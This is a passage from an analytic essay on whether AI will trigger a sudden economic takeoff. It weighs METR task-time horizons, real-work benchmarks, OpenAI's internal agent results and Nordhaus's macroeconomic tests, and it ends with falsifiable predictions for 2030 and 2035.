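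A different answer is that steady exponential progress is enough to cause a sudden change, without any break in the trend. *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* takes the finding that the length of tasks AI can complete keeps doubling, and assumes a doubling every six months. It also assumes that half of an industry's tasks take longer than some given time, a quarter take longer than twice that time, and so on. Each doubling would then halve the tasks left to people, and AI would go from doing half of an industry's tasks to 97 per cent in two years.

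In this scenario, AI capabilities improve smoothly, but the automation rate still changes suddenly. Machines would take over three quarters of the remaining tasks every year, which the essay acknowledges would break with the past trend. This makes the scenario easy to test, since the automation rate should jump as soon as firms start using what AI can do.

The weak step is the assumption about how task lengths are distributed. The length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled about three times a year. If machines were still taking over only 1.7 per cent of the remaining tasks a year, each doubling would remove about 0.5 per cent of them, not the 50 per cent the essay assumes. Nobody has measured where the true figure lies between these extremes. The essay calls its own assumption very aggressive and suggests that 9 per cent a year may be more reasonable. In its simple model, even that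 rate leads to a tenfold rise in productivity within one or two decades, but by 2026 it would have added only about four tasks to the list of 120.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht predicts that the effects of AI on work will at first resemble those of earlier automation. In the first phase, AI agents are better than people at some kinds of work, and displaced workers move to other tasks, as they did before. The second phase begins when agents no longer need people to manage them and are good at so many things that displaced workers have no other work to move to. Leicht guesses that the phases will be perhaps five years apart.

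This could well be right, but it comes closest to making the takeoff claim unfalsifiable, because both sides predict the same data throughout the first phase. Leicht admits that people who fear mass displacement will at first look wrong whether or not they are. Jones and Tonetti's simulations have a similar problem, because three different endings look alike for 75 years. A time limit makes the claim easier to test. If agents do much of the work in some field and people there are still managing them ten years later, the five-year guess was wrong. Leicht also wants governments to collect more detailed data on automation and AI companies to disclose more about how customers use their models, which would help show when the first phase is ending.

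The remaining answer is to use indicators that move earlier. Several exist, and some of them have moved a great deal.

### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known early indicator comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR pays experts to do tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve relating each AI model's success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI works on them.

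In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

This is faster than well-informed people expected. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls that the leading model in January had a horizon of about five hours. She forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one in five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks, a new model reached about 12 hours, and the latest figure is close to the top of her range.

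The time horizon's growth has accelerated without a sudden jump. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months. In January, METR (2026) revised the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizon itself. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Long tasks are the main problem, because in January METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks and estimated the others. The 95 per cent interval for the model with a 12-hour horizon ran from 5.3 to 66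 hours, which covers 13 months of progress at the current pace.

A steady doubling time also needn't mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. For AI, a task that takes a person 30 minutes is hardly more difficult than one that takes two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model moving through that easier range would appear to improve suddenly on METR's chart without having improved much.

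Another indicator shows a sharp break. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines data that OpenAI published on 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, including each model's log-perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell more in nine months than in the previous three years. This is strong evidence of a change in how well OpenAI's models learn. But the data cover only one company and one kind of text, and nobody knows how many more tasks machines can take over when perplexity falls by a given amount.

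### Results on real work

Most work is not in software, and METR's horizons are much shorter outside it. METR (2026) notes that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require looking at a screen and using a mouse, partly because the models process images poorly. One 2025 model had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, instead of on purpose-built tasks. The projects include product animations, architectural drawings and small games, and people judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. In the first results, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Half of the 240 projects had taken a freelancer more than eleven hours,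 well beyond any model's time horizon then, and many involved images, sound or video. Models have improved so much since that the figure is useful only as a baseline. The index could show a sudden change quickly, because scores started close to zero and each success is on work that a client once paid a person to do.

OpenAI's data on its own staff are more recent. In October 2026, its agents completed without help an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79 per cent of the tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*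 (Kahn, 2026) reports that staff had to step in during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

A success rate of 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours implies a 50 per cent horizon of a little under three hours, compared with about forty hours in METR's tests. The gap may be larger at higher reliability. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 per cent success, the horizons estimated from METR's chart are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's.

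The implications of this gap for a takeoff depend on whether it is growing. If it stays at 33-fold, or about five doublings, real work would follow METR's trend 18 months later. Naam finds that the gap has been widening, as OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart predicts. If that continues, METR's trend is a poor guide to the pace of automation. But four months is a short period, and the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents finish doubled in seven months.

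### From finishing a task to automating it

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can do every job:

- The people it times are new to the task. An employee who knows the project would be quicker, so AI has to do more to match them.
- Nearly all the tasks come from a few technical fields.
- A program can score most of the answers, while most jobs involve other people and have no clear measure of success.

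The last of these appears in METR's newest tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Unreliable work also saves less time than a success rate suggests. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, checking the AI's attempt takes one hour, and the person has to do the whole task whenever the AI fails:

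| AI's success rate | Person's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 hours | 25% |
| 80% | 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours | 55% |
| 100%, still checked | 1 hour | 75% |
| 100%, unchecked | 0 hours | 100% |

Only the last row of the table represents full automation. Firms won't stop checking a model's work until its failures are rare or do little harm, so a model can pass METR's 50 per cent success threshold on a task long before the task is fully automated. When firms do stop checking, the last quarter of the human time disappears at once. A gradual improvement in reliability could therefore cause a sudden change in automation.

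Even realistic tests have predicted economic effects poorly. OpenAI's GDPval consists of work samples that industry experts designed to resemble their own jobs. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) points out that models matched the experts soon after GDPval's release, while the economic effects stayed small. Its author therefore tried AI on three real tasks from their own job, and it failed at all of them. The author also doubts that AI would have replaced them if it had succeeded. For example, if AI learned to write good podcast questions, the hard part would become asking good follow-ups during the recording.

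In November 2026, Hong tested six models on tasks from the same organisation (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The six included the two models that lead the organisation's index of AI ability, but none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee.

Automation may show up first in AI research itself. Newsroom America describes a heavily redacted METR study which suggests that AI may be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Models of self-accelerating research would predict such a doubling early on. It would not appear in any national statistic, because the leading AI companies employ so few people.

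### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus looked for signs in the national accounts instead. His tests follow from a model in which growth explodes if the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is above one. In that case, firms and consumers would spend a growing share of their money on computers as they get cheaper. Capital would grow faster than output, capital's share of income would rise, and growth in productivity and wages would speed up.

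Using data from before generative AI, he found that two of these signs were present. Capital's share of income was rising, and so was information technology's share of the capital stock. The other tests failed. Neither productivity growth nor wages were accelerating, capital was not growing faster than output in the way the model predicts, and consumers were not shifting their spending towards information goods strongly enough. Even the two trends that passed were so slow that an explosion would have been many decades away.

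The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker showed a similar pattern in July 2026. The two passed tests are weak evidence for a takeoff, since rising markups can also raise capital's measured share. The failed tests are better evidence that no explosion was under way, but they give little warning of one. If yearly productivity growth normally varies by about a percentage point around its average, a jump from 2 to 20 per cent would be obvious within a year, but economists would need at least four years of data to be fairly sure of a rise from 2 to 3 per cent.

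### What each side should expect, and by when

We should be able to tell the main forecasts apart by the automated share within a decade. The table extends Jones and Tonetti's series in three ways. The last row uses GATE's default timeline and assumes that firms adopt AI as soon as it can do a task.

| Scenario | Automated share in 2030 | In 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Past pace, 1.7% a year | 83% | 85% |
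| Takeoff from 2026, 23% a year | 93% | 98% |
| Takeoff from 2030, at GATE's rates | 83% | 90% |

Someone who thinks a takeoff has already begun should expect about a dozen more of the 120 listed tasks to be automated by 2030 than the past trend implies. If a careful count finds only the usual one or two, that forecast is wrong. The same count would be consistent with GATE's timeline, which allows until about 2035 for the increase to appear.

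Sceptics should expect productivity growth to stay below roughly 3 per cent a year until 2030, as it did during the internet boom. They should also expect the large occupations most exposed to AI to shrink no faster than farming did, which was about a quarter per decade. Two or three years of growth above 5 per cent, outside a recovery from a recession, would be very hard to reconcile with the past pace of automation.

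Results on real work should come sooner. The Epoch AI author gives even odds that AI will be able to rebuild a complex interactive website by late 2027, publish a finished article on two websites by mid-2028, and write a good article by about the start of 2029.

OpenAI's figures allow an earlier test. If its agents' 50 per cent horizon on real research tasks doubles every 3.6 months, as it does in METR's tests, it should rise from just under three hours in October 2026 to a full working day by about spring 2027 and a working week by the end of that year. If the agents still fail most day-long tasks by then, proponents will have to stop using METR's trend to date a takeoff. If they finish half of the week-long tasks unaided, sceptics can no longer say that the gains are confined to tests.
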